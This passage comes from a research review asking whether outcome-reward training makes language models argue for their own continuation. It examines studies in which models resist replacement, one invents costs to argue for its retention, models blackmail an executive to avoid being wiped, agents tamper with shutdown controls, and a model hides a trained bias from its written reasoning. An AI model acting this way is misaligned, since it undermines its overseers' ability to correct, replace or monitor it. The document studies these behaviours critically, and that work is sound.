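A better method is to test saved copies of the same model. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) did this with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, running InstrumentalEval on checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning, at thirteen points during RLVR, and at the end. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses as a check.

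| Checkpoint | Instrumental responses | 95% interval | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 16–36% | 75.0% |
| Preference tuning | 38.2% | 28–49% | 64.5% |
| RLVR step 100 | 36.8% | 26–49% | 63.2% |
| RLVR step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% | 55.3% |
| RLVR step 450 | 35.5% | 25–46% | 64.5% |
| RLVR step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% | 77.6% |
| End of RLVR | 11.8% | 5–20% | 88.2% |

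Alparslan and colleagues say the rate rose during preference tuning and early RLVR, then fell. The evidence for a rise in early RLVR is weak. Most of the increase happened during preference tuning, and the rate stayed between 34% and 41% from step 50 to step 175. The peak at step 200 was only six scenarios above the level after preference tuning, and the rate was back at that level by the next checkpoint.

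The fall is larger and more gradual. To test it, the researchers compared scores scenario by scenario, which is more sensitive than comparing overall rates because some scenarios provoke bad responses from almost any model. Thirteen scenarios drew an instrumental response after supervised fine-tuning but not at the end of RLVR, and three did the reverse. The other 60 did not change. If training had no effect, a scenario would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur about 2% of the time.

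The paper's own tests use the full scores. A paired t-test checks whether the average difference per scenario is zero, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test is similar but uses ranks, so extreme scores matter less. The abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 respectively, while the body gives 0.009 and 0.02. Both tests were one-sided, checking only for a decrease, even though the theory being tested predicts an increase. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, raising the largest to about 0.06.

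However, these tests use supervised fine-tuning as the baseline, while RLVR started from the checkpoint after preference tuning. The count fell from 29 scenarios at that checkpoint to 9 after RLVR. Even if the two sets didn't overlap, which is the least favourable case, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 0.2% of the time. The drop in GPT-4o's scores during RLVR is therefore very unlikely to be noise.

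For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate was 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% at the end of RLVR. The researchers didn't test the checkpoint in between, so the drop could come from preference tuning, RLVR or both.

### Framing and judges

The steady decline in scores doesn't seem to come from the model becoming more sensitive to the sinister language in some scenarios. Alparslan and colleagues labelled each scenario by whether its tone was harmful, whether it served a social good and whether it presented humans as an obstacle. Together these labels explained about 15% of the variation in scores at a given checkpoint, and the effect of harmful tone changed direction several times during training.

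The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict a scenario's tone from its scores across the checkpoints, and it was right 75% of the time. They repeatedly removed the pattern the classifier relied on until its accuracy fell to 51%, close to chance. The average score still fell by 0.079 between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training. But the averages at all sixteen checkpoints matched the original ones to three decimal places, which would also happen if the procedure preserved averages automatically, so this check may not add much.

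A bigger problem is that the agreement between the judges is what we would see if Gemini had scored almost every response as zero. After supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4o marked 25% of responses as instrumental and the judges agreed on 75%. At the end of training, GPT-4o marked 11.8% and the judges agreed on 88.2%. The two percentages add up to exactly 100 at nine or more of the sixteen checkpoints and come close at the others. The average gap between the judges' scores is also nearly the same as GPT-4o's average score throughout. Alparslan and colleagues call the agreement moderate, at 69% on average, and suggest that the final responses were easier to classify, but near-constant zeros from Gemini would be a simpler explanation.

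If so, the agreement rose only because GPT-4o marked fewer responses as instrumental. Gemini would have marked almost none at any checkpoint, so its scores would show no decline. Either it applied a far stricter standard or something went wrong with its scoring. Either way, the result depends on one judge, and the obvious remedy would be to have people read a sample of the responses.

### A thousand tokens of a much longer trace

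The researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. Ettinger and colleagues report that the model's responses during reinforcement learning averaged 14,628 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000. The scenarios in InstrumentalEval probably need less thought than a competition problem, but GPT-4o may often have judged only the start of a trace, without seeing the plan the model settled on.

The cutoff could even have produced the decline. If a model takes longer to reach its plan, fewer plans appear in the first 1,024 tokens and the measured rate falls, even though the reasoning as a whole hasn't changed. Ettinger and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model's responses became slightly shorter early in RLVR and then slowly longer, which roughly matches the timing of the decline. This is only a possibility, because the lengths come from training prompts, not these scenarios. Anyone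 with the released checkpoints could test it by letting the model finish its reasoning.

The study is also only indirectly about arguments for continuing. The reported rate combines six kinds of behaviour, one of which is evading shutdown, so arguments against shutdown could have become more common while deception became less common. The model could only write in these scenarios, and Alparslan and colleagues claim only that its outputs changed.

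### What the training rewarded

The RLVR stage used 104,869 prompts:

| Task | Prompts | What earned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 30,186 | Meeting every stated constraint |
| Mathematics | 30,186 | The right answer |
| Programming | 23,110 | Passing tests |
| General chat | 21,387 | A score from a language model |

None of these categories involves an agent that someone might interrupt, so, as with R1-Zero, any effect on arguments against shutdown must come from generalization. The result therefore tests whether training on ordinary problems leads models to argue for staying in operation, but not what happens when an agent earns reward by continuing.

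It is unclear why the rate fell. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that RLVR concentrates a model on solutions it already favours, making less likely text even rarer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) similarly describes RLVR as collapsing reasoning onto narrower patterns. But instrumental responses weren't unlikely when RLVR began, since the model gave them in more than a third of scenarios. Alparslan and colleagues also point to the penalty that keeps a model close to a reference copy, but Ettinger and colleagues removed that penalty from this RLVR stage, so it can't explain a decline there.

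The mixture of tasks may matter more. Qwen3 32B scored responses to the chat tasks for quality, and such a judge might well give a devious plan a low score. The instruction-following tasks could also have taught the model to stay within what the user asked.

There is some support for this in tests of harmful requests. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested versions of Olmo 3 that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on different tasks. On a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of harmful requests. After reinforcement learning, the rate depended heavily on the tasks:

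| Reinforcement learning on | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 10.3% |
| A mixture | 20.2% |
| Programming | 25.7% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% |
| General chat | 55.7% |

The same starting model became much safer or considerably less safe depending on the tasks it was trained on. Helping with a harmful request is a different failure from arguing against shutdown, but these results make it doubtful that outcome-based training has one general effect on either. They are also evidence against the idea that chat training caused the decline, at least when chat is the only task.

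Latif and colleagues also tested the checkpoints of the main 7-billion-parameter model. On SORRY-Bench, unsafe answers became more common after preference tuning and then less common after RLVR, a pattern similar to the InstrumentalEval results. But on a second benchmark, the final model was slightly less safe than after supervised fine-tuning (15.3% against 13.8%). *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues more generally that RLVR can improve reasoning without weakening a model's safeguards.

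The rise during preference tuning also needs an explanation. In that stage, the model learned to prefer responses from Qwen3 32B over those from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Nobody selected these pairs based on their content about shutdown. The larger model may play out scenarios more fully, including the unpleasant parts, but no one has tested this.

### Arguing from both sides of a replacement

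A model can learn to avoid sinister language and still favour its own survival in its decisions. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) measured this by looking for inconsistent choices. The researchers gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company considers replacing one AI system with another that scores slightly better on average. Each model faced every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement, with the same scores both times.

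Most models gave inconsistent advice in more than 40% of scenarios, recommending keeping the old system when they were the old system and switching when they were the new one. A model might reasonably think a small improvement isn't worth the trouble of switching, but then it should think so in both roles.

One trace shows how such a choice can come about. The model noted that the replacement was better on all four measures, then wrote, "I should mention stability, interpretability, and integration costs to argue for retention". The prompt had mentioned none of these costs, so the model's argument for continuing didn't come from the facts it was given.

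The paper doesn't sort models by training method. Its nearest comparison is between two versions of Qwen3-30B: Instruct was inconsistent in 76.6% of scenarios and Thinking in 33.2%. Migliarini and colleagues partly attribute the lower rate to the Thinking version's reinforcement learning. However, Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without reasoning, was inconsistent in 41.6% of scenarios with reasoning on and 85.6% with it off, though its training was the same in both cases. That gap is as large as the one between the two 30B versions, so all of the improvement could come from writing out the reasoning before deciding. Among DeepSeek's models, the reasoning models R1 and V3.2-Speciale were somewhat more inconsistent than the ordinary V3.2.

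The test may also measure loyalty to an assigned role more than a wish to survive, since a model might argue for whichever system it is told it is. The researchers partly addressed this by adding a neutral version, in which the model judged two systems and was told it was neither. In the most inconsistent models, the choices made as the replacement mostly matched the neutral ones, while those made as the existing system did not. The distortion therefore came mainly from resisting replacement, though role loyalty could produce the same pattern if the existing system had the weaker case.

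Some models also suspected they were being tested. Adding the words "This is an evaluation" lowered the Thinking version's rate from 33.2% to 19.7%. But when the researchers suppressed the internal signal of this suspicion in two models, neither became more inconsistent, so there is no sign that suspicion was hiding a larger bias.

### What a decisive study would vary

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". It found that no study's results could be relied on to carry over to real use. To isolate the effect of training, researchers still need both realistic tests and controlled experiments that start several training runs from one checkpoint and change one thing at a time.

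| Run | Tasks | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mathematics and code | Correct results |
| B | Mathematics and code | Random |
| C | Agent tasks with blocks and requests to stop | Finishing only |
| D | The same agent tasks | Finishing, and stopping when that is right |

Comparing A with B would show whether rewarding correct answers to ordinary problems makes arguments for continuing more common, since B would reveal changes unrelated to the reward. Comparing C with D would show whether it matters that stopping earns nothing. The blocked-agent calculation predicts that it does, if the reward for stopping in D is larger than the average reward for continuing. If the arguments became more common in C but not in A, the cause would be the kind of task rather than outcome reward in general.

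The researchers would need to repeat each run several times, because two runs with identical settings can produce different results. They would test checkpoints throughout, as Alparslan and colleagues did, but let the model finish writing. They would count arguments for continuing separately from other instrumental reasoning, and would need more scenarios. They would need about 250 responses in each of two independent sets to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 25% to 15%.

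Researchers would also have to check what the agent does. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is a good example of how to do this. Agents do routine computer work, such as finishing an analysis before the company retires the machine they run on. A program then checks whether the agent tampered with the shutdown controls or took another forbidden shortcut, so nobody has to interpret its reasoning. Across ten models, agents took a forbidden shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the permitted route was blocked. In another version, the shortcut was allowed but useless, which helps to separate agents that take it for a purpose from those that take it even when it serves none.

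With actions this rare, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take more than 400 test runs for each trained model. The test should also include a model known to argue for its own continued operation, to confirm that the measurement can detect such arguments. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes making such a model by fine-tuning it on short answers that treat its continued operation as worth preserving. In new situations, including one where it worked as a university help desk during an account migration, the model argued against being replaced, citing losses such as accumulated context and unfinished work.

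That experiment also shows that a model can learn these arguments from imitation alone, so all the runs should start from a checkpoint, such as one from Olmo 3, whose fine-tuning data researchers can search for such arguments. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reinforcement learning run took about fifteen days at first and six after Ettinger and colleagues improved their software, so a well-funded laboratory could do a small set of these runs.

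## Is the argument for continuing worked out each time or repeated from habit?

Existing experiments don't settle whether models work out the argument for continuing each time or repeat it from habit, though several come close. Agents respond to some facts about whether their work is finished, which is evidence that they work it out each time, but they also repeat old actions after the task has changed. In one experiment, training gave a model a preference that it never stated, and the model wrote a new argument for it each time.

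### Thinking as an action

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, by Josiah Hanna and Nicholas Corrado, treats thinking as something an agent chooses to do. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that takes actions, moves between states and collects rewards. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes a reward worth less for every step the agent waits for it.

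Hanna and Corrado add thought states and thought actions to a Markov decision process, and call the result a thought Markov decision process. A thought state $\tau$ is a setting inside the agent that affects what it does next. A thought action changes the thought state, but earns no reward and does not affect the outside world. At every step, the agent takes either an ordinary action or a thought action. For a language model, the thought state is the trace so far, and each new token of reasoning is a thought action.

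Let $v(s,\tau)$ be the discounted reward that the agent can expect when the outside world is in state $s$ and its thought state is $\tau$. An optimal policy never takes a thought action. Suppose it did, and took its first ordinary action only after $k$ thoughts, in thought state $\tilde\tau$. Then

$$v(s,\tau)=\gamma^{k}\,v(s,\tilde\tau)$$

The agent could have taken the same ordinary action immediately and avoided the delay. With $\gamma=0.9$, two thoughts waste 19% of the value.

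Thinking can still help an agent that isn't optimal yet. Theorem 5 concerns one round of policy improvement, in which the agent reconsiders each choice on the assumption that it will afterwards behave as it did before. If the round replaces an ordinary action with a thought that leads from $\tau$ to $\tau'$, then $v(s,\tau')>v(s,\tau)$, which means the agent already behaved better in the new thought state. The improvement must also outweigh the delay. If the best ordinary action is worth 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent would earn 0.6 after the thought, the thought is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and learning selects it. Learning wouldn't select the thought if the agent would earn only 0.55 after it, because the thought would then be worth 0.495.

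The paper's example is a corridor of ten squares with a reward at the right end. The agent has two thought states. It always walks left in the first and right in the second.

| Rounds of learning | What the agent does from the first thought state |
|---|---|
| 1 | Switches to the second thought state, then walks right |
| 4 | Walks right directly near the goal, but thinks first when farther away |
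| 10 | Walks right from every square without thinking |

Direct action spreads backwards from the goal. Once the next square needs no thought, stepping straight onto it saves a move.

A learned step of thinking can therefore become a cached conclusion. An agent might at first continue because it has thought about what stopping would lose, and later continue without thinking about it. Arguments for continuing could then become rarer in its traces even though the agent was no more willing to stop. This is another reason to interpret the falling rate of instrumental responses in Olmo 3 cautiously.

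But the corridor only shows that this can happen. The thought there is a switch with no premises, and walking right is always correct. In Hanna and Corrado's experiment with a neural network, the agent kept thinking, but less often. It had to visit the bottom right corner of a grid and then the top left, and had already learned each trip separately, along with a symbol that announced it. During reinforcement learning, the share of its steps that were thoughts fell from about 30% to about 15%, or roughly two thoughts per journey. It announced each corner before walking there.

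Another agent, which could not output the symbols, learned the same task more slowly. It used its own first few moves as the cue, so ordinary actions can sometimes serve the same purpose as a thought.

### Where language models break the theory

The condition in Theorem 5 seems to hold for language models. Hanna and Corrado had eleven models add up several four-digit numbers, and all eleven did better when the prompt included the running totals. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 5% to 96%. The totals were correct and left only one addition to do, so the test measures how much a good thought helps, but not whether a model would come up with it.

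The discount factor is a bigger problem. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), it is typically 1 in RLVR, so delay doesn't reduce the reward. The proof then no longer rules out thinking, and an agent has no incentive to drop a thought it no longer needs. Length limits and penalties on long traces can restore some of that incentive.

The theory also assumes that rewards are never negative. An agent that expected only penalties could do best by thinking forever, so training runs that penalize failure may encourage thinking merely to avoid the penalty. The theory further assumes that nothing outside the agent changes while it thinks, which isn't true when the agent has a deadline.

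In the corridor, the agent can store a separate choice for every combination of square and thought, so a direct action can always replace a thought. But a transformer sometimes has to write out its steps, as in the task with two chains of arrows, so thoughts that carry out a long calculation should survive training. An argument for continuing is usually short, and getting from "the file is locked" to "keep going" takes very little calculation, so it may be one of the easier thoughts for training to replace. Similarly, the Qwen model that learned Countdown stopped writing remarks about its guesses but kept checking them.

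### The devaluation test

To find out whether an action serves a goal or has become a habit, animal researchers typically make the reward worthless and see whether the action stops. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food for free. They then paired food with illness to make some rats averse to the earned food and the others averse to the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, those averse to the earned food pressed it less than the others did.

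No food arrived during this test, so the rats couldn't learn during it that pressing now produced something unpleasant. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. The illness alone can't explain the difference, because the second group had an equally strong aversion to a different food.

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes how extended repetition can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. However, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people this way. A long training run is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that an agent's argument for continuing has become habitual.

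The devaluation can also be too weak. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers will then mistake goal-directed actions for habits. A person who still partly wants the reward has a reason to keep working for it.

Schulz and Scheuber's *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes how to run the test on a trained agent. Researchers would train one copy briefly and an identical copy for a long time. They would then make the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and test both copies without feedback. If only the copy with long training keeps taking the action, and it can still identify which action earns which outcome, the result suggests habit. If both copies keep taking the action and neither can identify which outcome it earns,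 the problem is poor knowledge.

Schulz and Scheuber warn that behaviour alone is rarely enough to tell whether an action is a habit, because an agent can solve a simple task in many ways. Their main test would be to silence the internal pathway that links the cue to the action, if researchers can find it.

### Three tests for an argument

Devaluation changes what an outcome is worth. The nearest equivalent for an argument is to change the facts that support it. In the invoice agent's changed notes, the books are already closed, so stopping loses nothing. Researchers could also keep the argument out of the trace, or vary how much depends on it, for example by leaving 2 invoices uncopied instead of 189.

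| | Make the premise false | Keep the argument out of the trace | Vary the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live derivation | The argument disappears and the agent stops | The agent continues less often | The argument becomes more common as stopping costs more |
| Cached derivation | The argument remains, or another replaces it | The agent continues less often, if the argument affects its action | The argument is about equally common whatever the stakes |
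| Cached conclusion | The agent continues, with or without a reason | The agent continues as before | The agent continues about equally often whatever the stakes |

Keeping the argument out of the written text can't show whether the agent works out the argument each time or repeats it from habit, because both can depend on that text. Making one of the argument's premises false can, provided that the agent has taken in the new fact. Researchers should therefore ask the agent afterwards whether the office has closed its books. If it answers wrongly, it may have continued because it misread the notes, not from habit. Researchers should also run a control in which they change an irrelevant detail, such as the name of the person who wrote the notes, much as Adams and Dickinson gave their control rats an aversion to the other food.

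The argument could also come from pretraining text. Schulz and Scheuber suggest comparing the trained model with a "told copy", the same model before that training, with a description of the training in its prompt. If the told copy argues the same way, the description was enough to produce the argument, and the result doesn't show that reward produced it. They audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them. None of the studies of models trained on text had ruled out this explanation.

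*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* describes a model that learned to argue against being replaced, which would also be a useful check on these tests. One version was trained on answers that gave the model a personal stake in surviving. Another was trained on answers that recommended keeping it running only for operational reasons. The first version argued more strongly for its survival. If its arguments disappeared once the premises were false, either the test would be too weak or the model would have learned something more flexible than a fixed argument.

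### When the premise is false

Some results from the shutdown and grader experiments provide a rough version of this test. Models always accepted shutdown after submitting their answers, and they resisted least when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task. o3's awareness of being evaluated increased when a high score would block its deployment, but not when the researchers reversed the incentive.

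All of these support the view that the agent works out the argument each time, but they are easy tests. A finished or cancelled task is hard to miss, and an agent could pass by learning to argue for continuing only while a task is open. The invoice test is harder because the task stays open while the loss from stopping disappears. Mythos 5 got a comparable fact wrong when it gave up a search, apparently because it misjudged how many tokens it had left.

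Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a devaluation test on language agents in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. Partway through a task, they replaced its description with "xxxx" and let the agents ask what the user wanted. GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking in 81.3% of responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in a simulated science laboratory and 94.6% in an online shop. In the household, the rate was 99.7% when the next step was obvious from recent events, such as opening a cupboard the agent had just reached, and 28.9% when it was not.

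Some of these actions may have been harmless exploration, but others clearly weren't. In the shop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted 960 times without asking, and in 920 of those cases it stated that the requirements were unknown. A second model classified all 920 as depending on the missing information.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the task with one for which the original next action was wrong, and measured how often the agent took that action anyway. In most settings, the agent did this more often as supervised fine-tuning went on. The one model they tested with reinforcement learning also did it more often after that training. They then fine-tuned a model on examples that restated the task first. In one case, the model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

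That model's trace included the new fact, so the model hadn't missed it. Its action looks like a reflex or a cached conclusion, because a cached derivation would also have produced an outdated argument.

Outcome reward can also have the opposite effect. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models from scratch on 9 million text games, so that they knew exactly what the models had learned beforehand. In one game, a key usually opens a chest four times out of five. Occasionally the lock has changed, the key never works and a hammer does. If a share $\nu$ of locks have changed, then after $k$ failures with the key the probability of a changed lock is

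$$\pi(k)=\frac{\nu}{\nu+(1-\nu)\,0.2^{k}}$$

With $\nu=0.05$, this probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching to the hammer is the better choice above about 44%, so the agent should try the key twice. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, closely matching the probabilities. After training, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time. Training made the models follow the evidence more decisively, even though most of the rewards came from using the key.

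This worked only if the models already switched often enough. When at most one in 232 decisions in the games they had learned from was a switch, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and reinforcement learning cut the models' already small probability of switching by a quarter to a half. The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the expected number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt switched and won. When that number was about 35, a run had an even chance of learning.

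These models wrote no reasoning, and switching tools is a way of continuing. But the implication is worrying if we replace the hammer with "report the block". The same kind of reward could teach an agent to check whether it should stop, or make it more likely to press on, depending on how often stopping appears and succeeds during training.

### When the argument is missing

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether arguments for survival cause models to blackmail. They used a version of Anthropic's fictional company scenario, in which an AI system learns from emails that an executive will wipe it at five o'clock and is having an affair. They collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1. They cut each trace at every sentence and had the model generate the rest again 100 times from each cut.

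After a sentence is deleted, the model may write the same thing a few lines later, so Macar and colleagues repeated the deletion until the idea stayed out and counted the attempts. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts. Removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

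A strong cached derivation should have kept coming back, so this is evidence against one in that scenario. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a null finding, that they tested few scenarios and that they looked only at the written text. They may also have counted some arguments for continuing, such as "if they wipe me, the project fails", as assessments of the situation. Uuk and colleagues add that in the original experiments, harmful action was the only option that preserved the model's goal, so the models may have been solving a puzzle more than protecting themselves.

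Macar and colleagues also found that the effect of editing a model's reasoning depends heavily on who writes the new sentences. When they inserted sentences they had written to express doubt or ethical concern, the rate of blackmail hardly changed. When they had the model produce such sentences itself and kept those, the rate sometimes fell to zero. Someone who pastes "I don't need to finish this" into a trace could therefore wrongly conclude that the reasoning has no influence.

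In other experiments, the reasoning does influence the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) pairs the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the agent gave 60% to 67% probability to the action that matched the reasoning and 13% to 17% to the one that matched the prompt. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), a robot with a corrupted instruction succeeded in 11.5% of trials. When the researchers left the instruction corrupted but inserted correct reasoning, it succeeded in 59.3%.

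Changing a single fact within the reasoning has much less effect. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes agents that moved a file if it was unlocked and left it alone if it was locked. Reversing the lock status in their reasoning traces changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair of cases. One edited trace listed a file as "unlocked" but still contained the old conclusion "don't touch", and the agent left the file alone. Researchers who want to make a premise false should therefore do so before the agent starts reasoning, or it may rely on a conclusion it has already written down.

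Models can also correct errors in a reasoning trace. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), when a model continued from an inserted error, it sometimes carried the error forward, sometimes ignored it, and corrected it in 27% of cases. How much the written reasoning mattered depended on the difficulty of the task.

### Whether rewarded reasoning causes the answer

None of these editing experiments measures how reward changes the influence of the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, by Qinan Yu and colleagues, does. They cut a trace after its first $k$ tokens and make the model answer immediately. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's original answer at that point and $p_T$ is the probability after all $T$ tokens, the causal importance of reasoning is

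$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. With natural logarithms, it runs from 0 to 0.69. A rise in the answer's probability from 10% to 90% gives a divergence of about 0.37, while a rise from 85% to 90% gives only about 0.003. A CIR near zero means the model would have given the same answer with little or no reasoning.

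Yu and colleagues also measure whether the reasoning is clear enough for another model to use. They remove the answer from the trace and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. The trace passes if the second model reaches the same answer both times.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, one at a time. CIR fell during training on 19 of them and finished below 0.1 on 18, and clarity fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes and intersections, and its answers depended on them. On matrix puzzles, it became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

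The researchers then trained other copies to answer without any reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended low, these copies did about as well as the reasoning model, averaging 5 points higher. The reasoning model scored 18 points higher on the other puzzles. So on some puzzles, outcome reward had left the model writing traces it hardly used.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. Fine-tuning on 64 traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to about 0.4 on eight of the worst puzzles. Rewarding CIR or clarity directly also improved both measures without lowering accuracy. Neither remedy would rule out a cached derivation, because even when a high CIR shows that the answer depends on the reasoning, the reasoning may not depend on the facts.

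### A bias that went unspoken

*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, shows how a preference can shape reasoning without appearing in it. The researchers asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about loan applications, then approve or reject them. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model learned the rule after about 150 steps and followed it in about 99.5% of new cases.

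The model never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of responses, about as often as before training, but usually only when summarizing the application. One 65-year-old applicant's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The model called the shortfall a minor concern when he was Canadian, but a sign of financial strain when the researchers changed only his nationality to American.

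Nationality mostly affected the model's decisions by slanting its reasoning. The researchers took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, kept that reasoning fixed and switched the nationality in the prompt. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same. If the model had decided from nationality alone and added the reasoning for show, we would expect more of them to change.

They also tried other rules, based on age, education or income. Training made the model cite the relevant attribute more often if citing it had been correlated with correct answers before training, and less often if it had been correlated with wrong ones. This is what $S_1-S_0$ would predict, although the changes were small. The model never cited nationality to begin with, so there was nothing to reinforce.

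Macar and colleagues found a similar slant when they gave a model hints about multiple-choice questions. They took reasoning that had followed a wrong hint without mentioning it and added it, one sentence at a time, to a prompt with no hint. The model became more likely to choose the hinted answer, usually gradually rather than because of any one sentence. Models with a hint also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so the hint may have influenced them partly by leading them to raise fewer doubts.

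A trained preference for continuing could work the same way. The agent would judge the missing invoices to be serious whenever there was a way round the lock, and it would be slow to question that judgement. Its arguments could use true facts and differ from case to case, so they would look like live derivations. Removing them from the trace would also change its behaviour, as it would with a live derivation. But the conclusion would be cached, and the agent would construct a new argument for it on each run. To detect this, researchers need matched cases that differ only in whether the argument favours continuing.

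### When the stakes change

Migliarini and colleagues have such matched cases, because their models faced every replacement decision both as the existing system and as the proposed replacement. The biased models that invented costs of switching in the first role dismissed those costs in the second, and might call a slight improvement a "critical competitive advantage". Their arguments changed to suit the role, which resembles the slanted reasoning about loans.

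The models gave inconsistent advice most often when the replacement was less than two percentage points better, and less often as the gap grew. If they had been repeating a fixed argument regardless of the facts, the rate wouldn't have depended on the gap. They seem to have argued for themselves mainly when the evidence was close enough to allow it.

The models responded less clearly to danger. In another version, the existing system was a known security risk that sometimes produced malicious code. If the models had weighed this properly, they should have recommended replacing it from either side. Yet the rate of inconsistent advice rose in three of the six models and fell in the other three. The average was 52%, compared with 56% in the ordinary version.

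The inconsistency rate of gpt-oss-20b fell as reasoning effort increased, from 69.8% at low effort to 54.8% at medium and 37.9% at high. This is hard to reconcile with the bias being a stored argument, since longer traces would give such an argument more chances to appear. The results fit better with a preference that the model has before it reasons and that careful reasoning partly corrects.

The shutdown experiments give only a little evidence about stakes. With Google DeepMind's clarified instruction, telling Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced made no difference. This changed the stakes for the model. Testing the stakes for the task would require changing how many problems remained or who needed the answers.

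### Habits of attention

Even when an agent works out the argument for continuing each time, it may rely on a habit of attention, because training may have taught it to always ask first what would be lost by stopping. The argument could have true premises and sound logic, yet the habit would still determine which facts the agent considered. There is some evidence that training shifts attention in this way. Liu and colleagues found that as fine-tuning went on, their models generally paid less attention to the task description and more to what was immediately in front of them.

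The difference between working out the argument for continuing each time and repeating it from habit can be treated as a matter of degree, which researchers could measure. A simple measure of an agent's sensitivity is the percentage of traces that contain the argument when stopping would lose something, minus the percentage when stopping would lose nothing. An agent that makes the argument in 70% of traces in the first case and 5% in the second has a sensitivity of 65 percentage points, while one that makes it in 70% and 60% has a sensitivity of 10. An agent's sensitivity may differ from task to task.

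Even a sensitivity of 65 points wouldn't rule out a habit of attention, because an agent could check carefully what stopping would lose and never consider what continuing might damage. To test for this, researchers would have to add a reason against continuing, such as a note that somebody locked invoice 212 because the customer disputes it and the backup copy is wrong. If the agent can repeat this when asked, but its trace discusses only the deadline and the missing invoices, then it has a habit of looking only for the harm in stopping.

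## What could training do differently?

Developers could reward models for honestly reporting that they are blocked, change the training prompt, penalize unwanted reasoning, or train agents to have no preference about when a run ends. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on cheating, refusals and choices about shutdown. How well they would work against arguments for continuing is partly guesswork.

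### Paying for an honest report

When an honest report earns more on average than continuing, training makes a blocked agent less inclined to look for another way. The closest experiments use unanswerable questions. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for correctly answering a solvable problem or saying "I don't know" to an unsolvable one, and 0 for anything else.

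This reward can also encourage giving up. Suppose the model thinks a problem is solvable with probability $q$, and that it would get a solvable one right with probability $s$. Answering earns $qs$ on average and refusing earns $1-q$, so refusing pays better when

$$q<\frac{1}{1+s}$$

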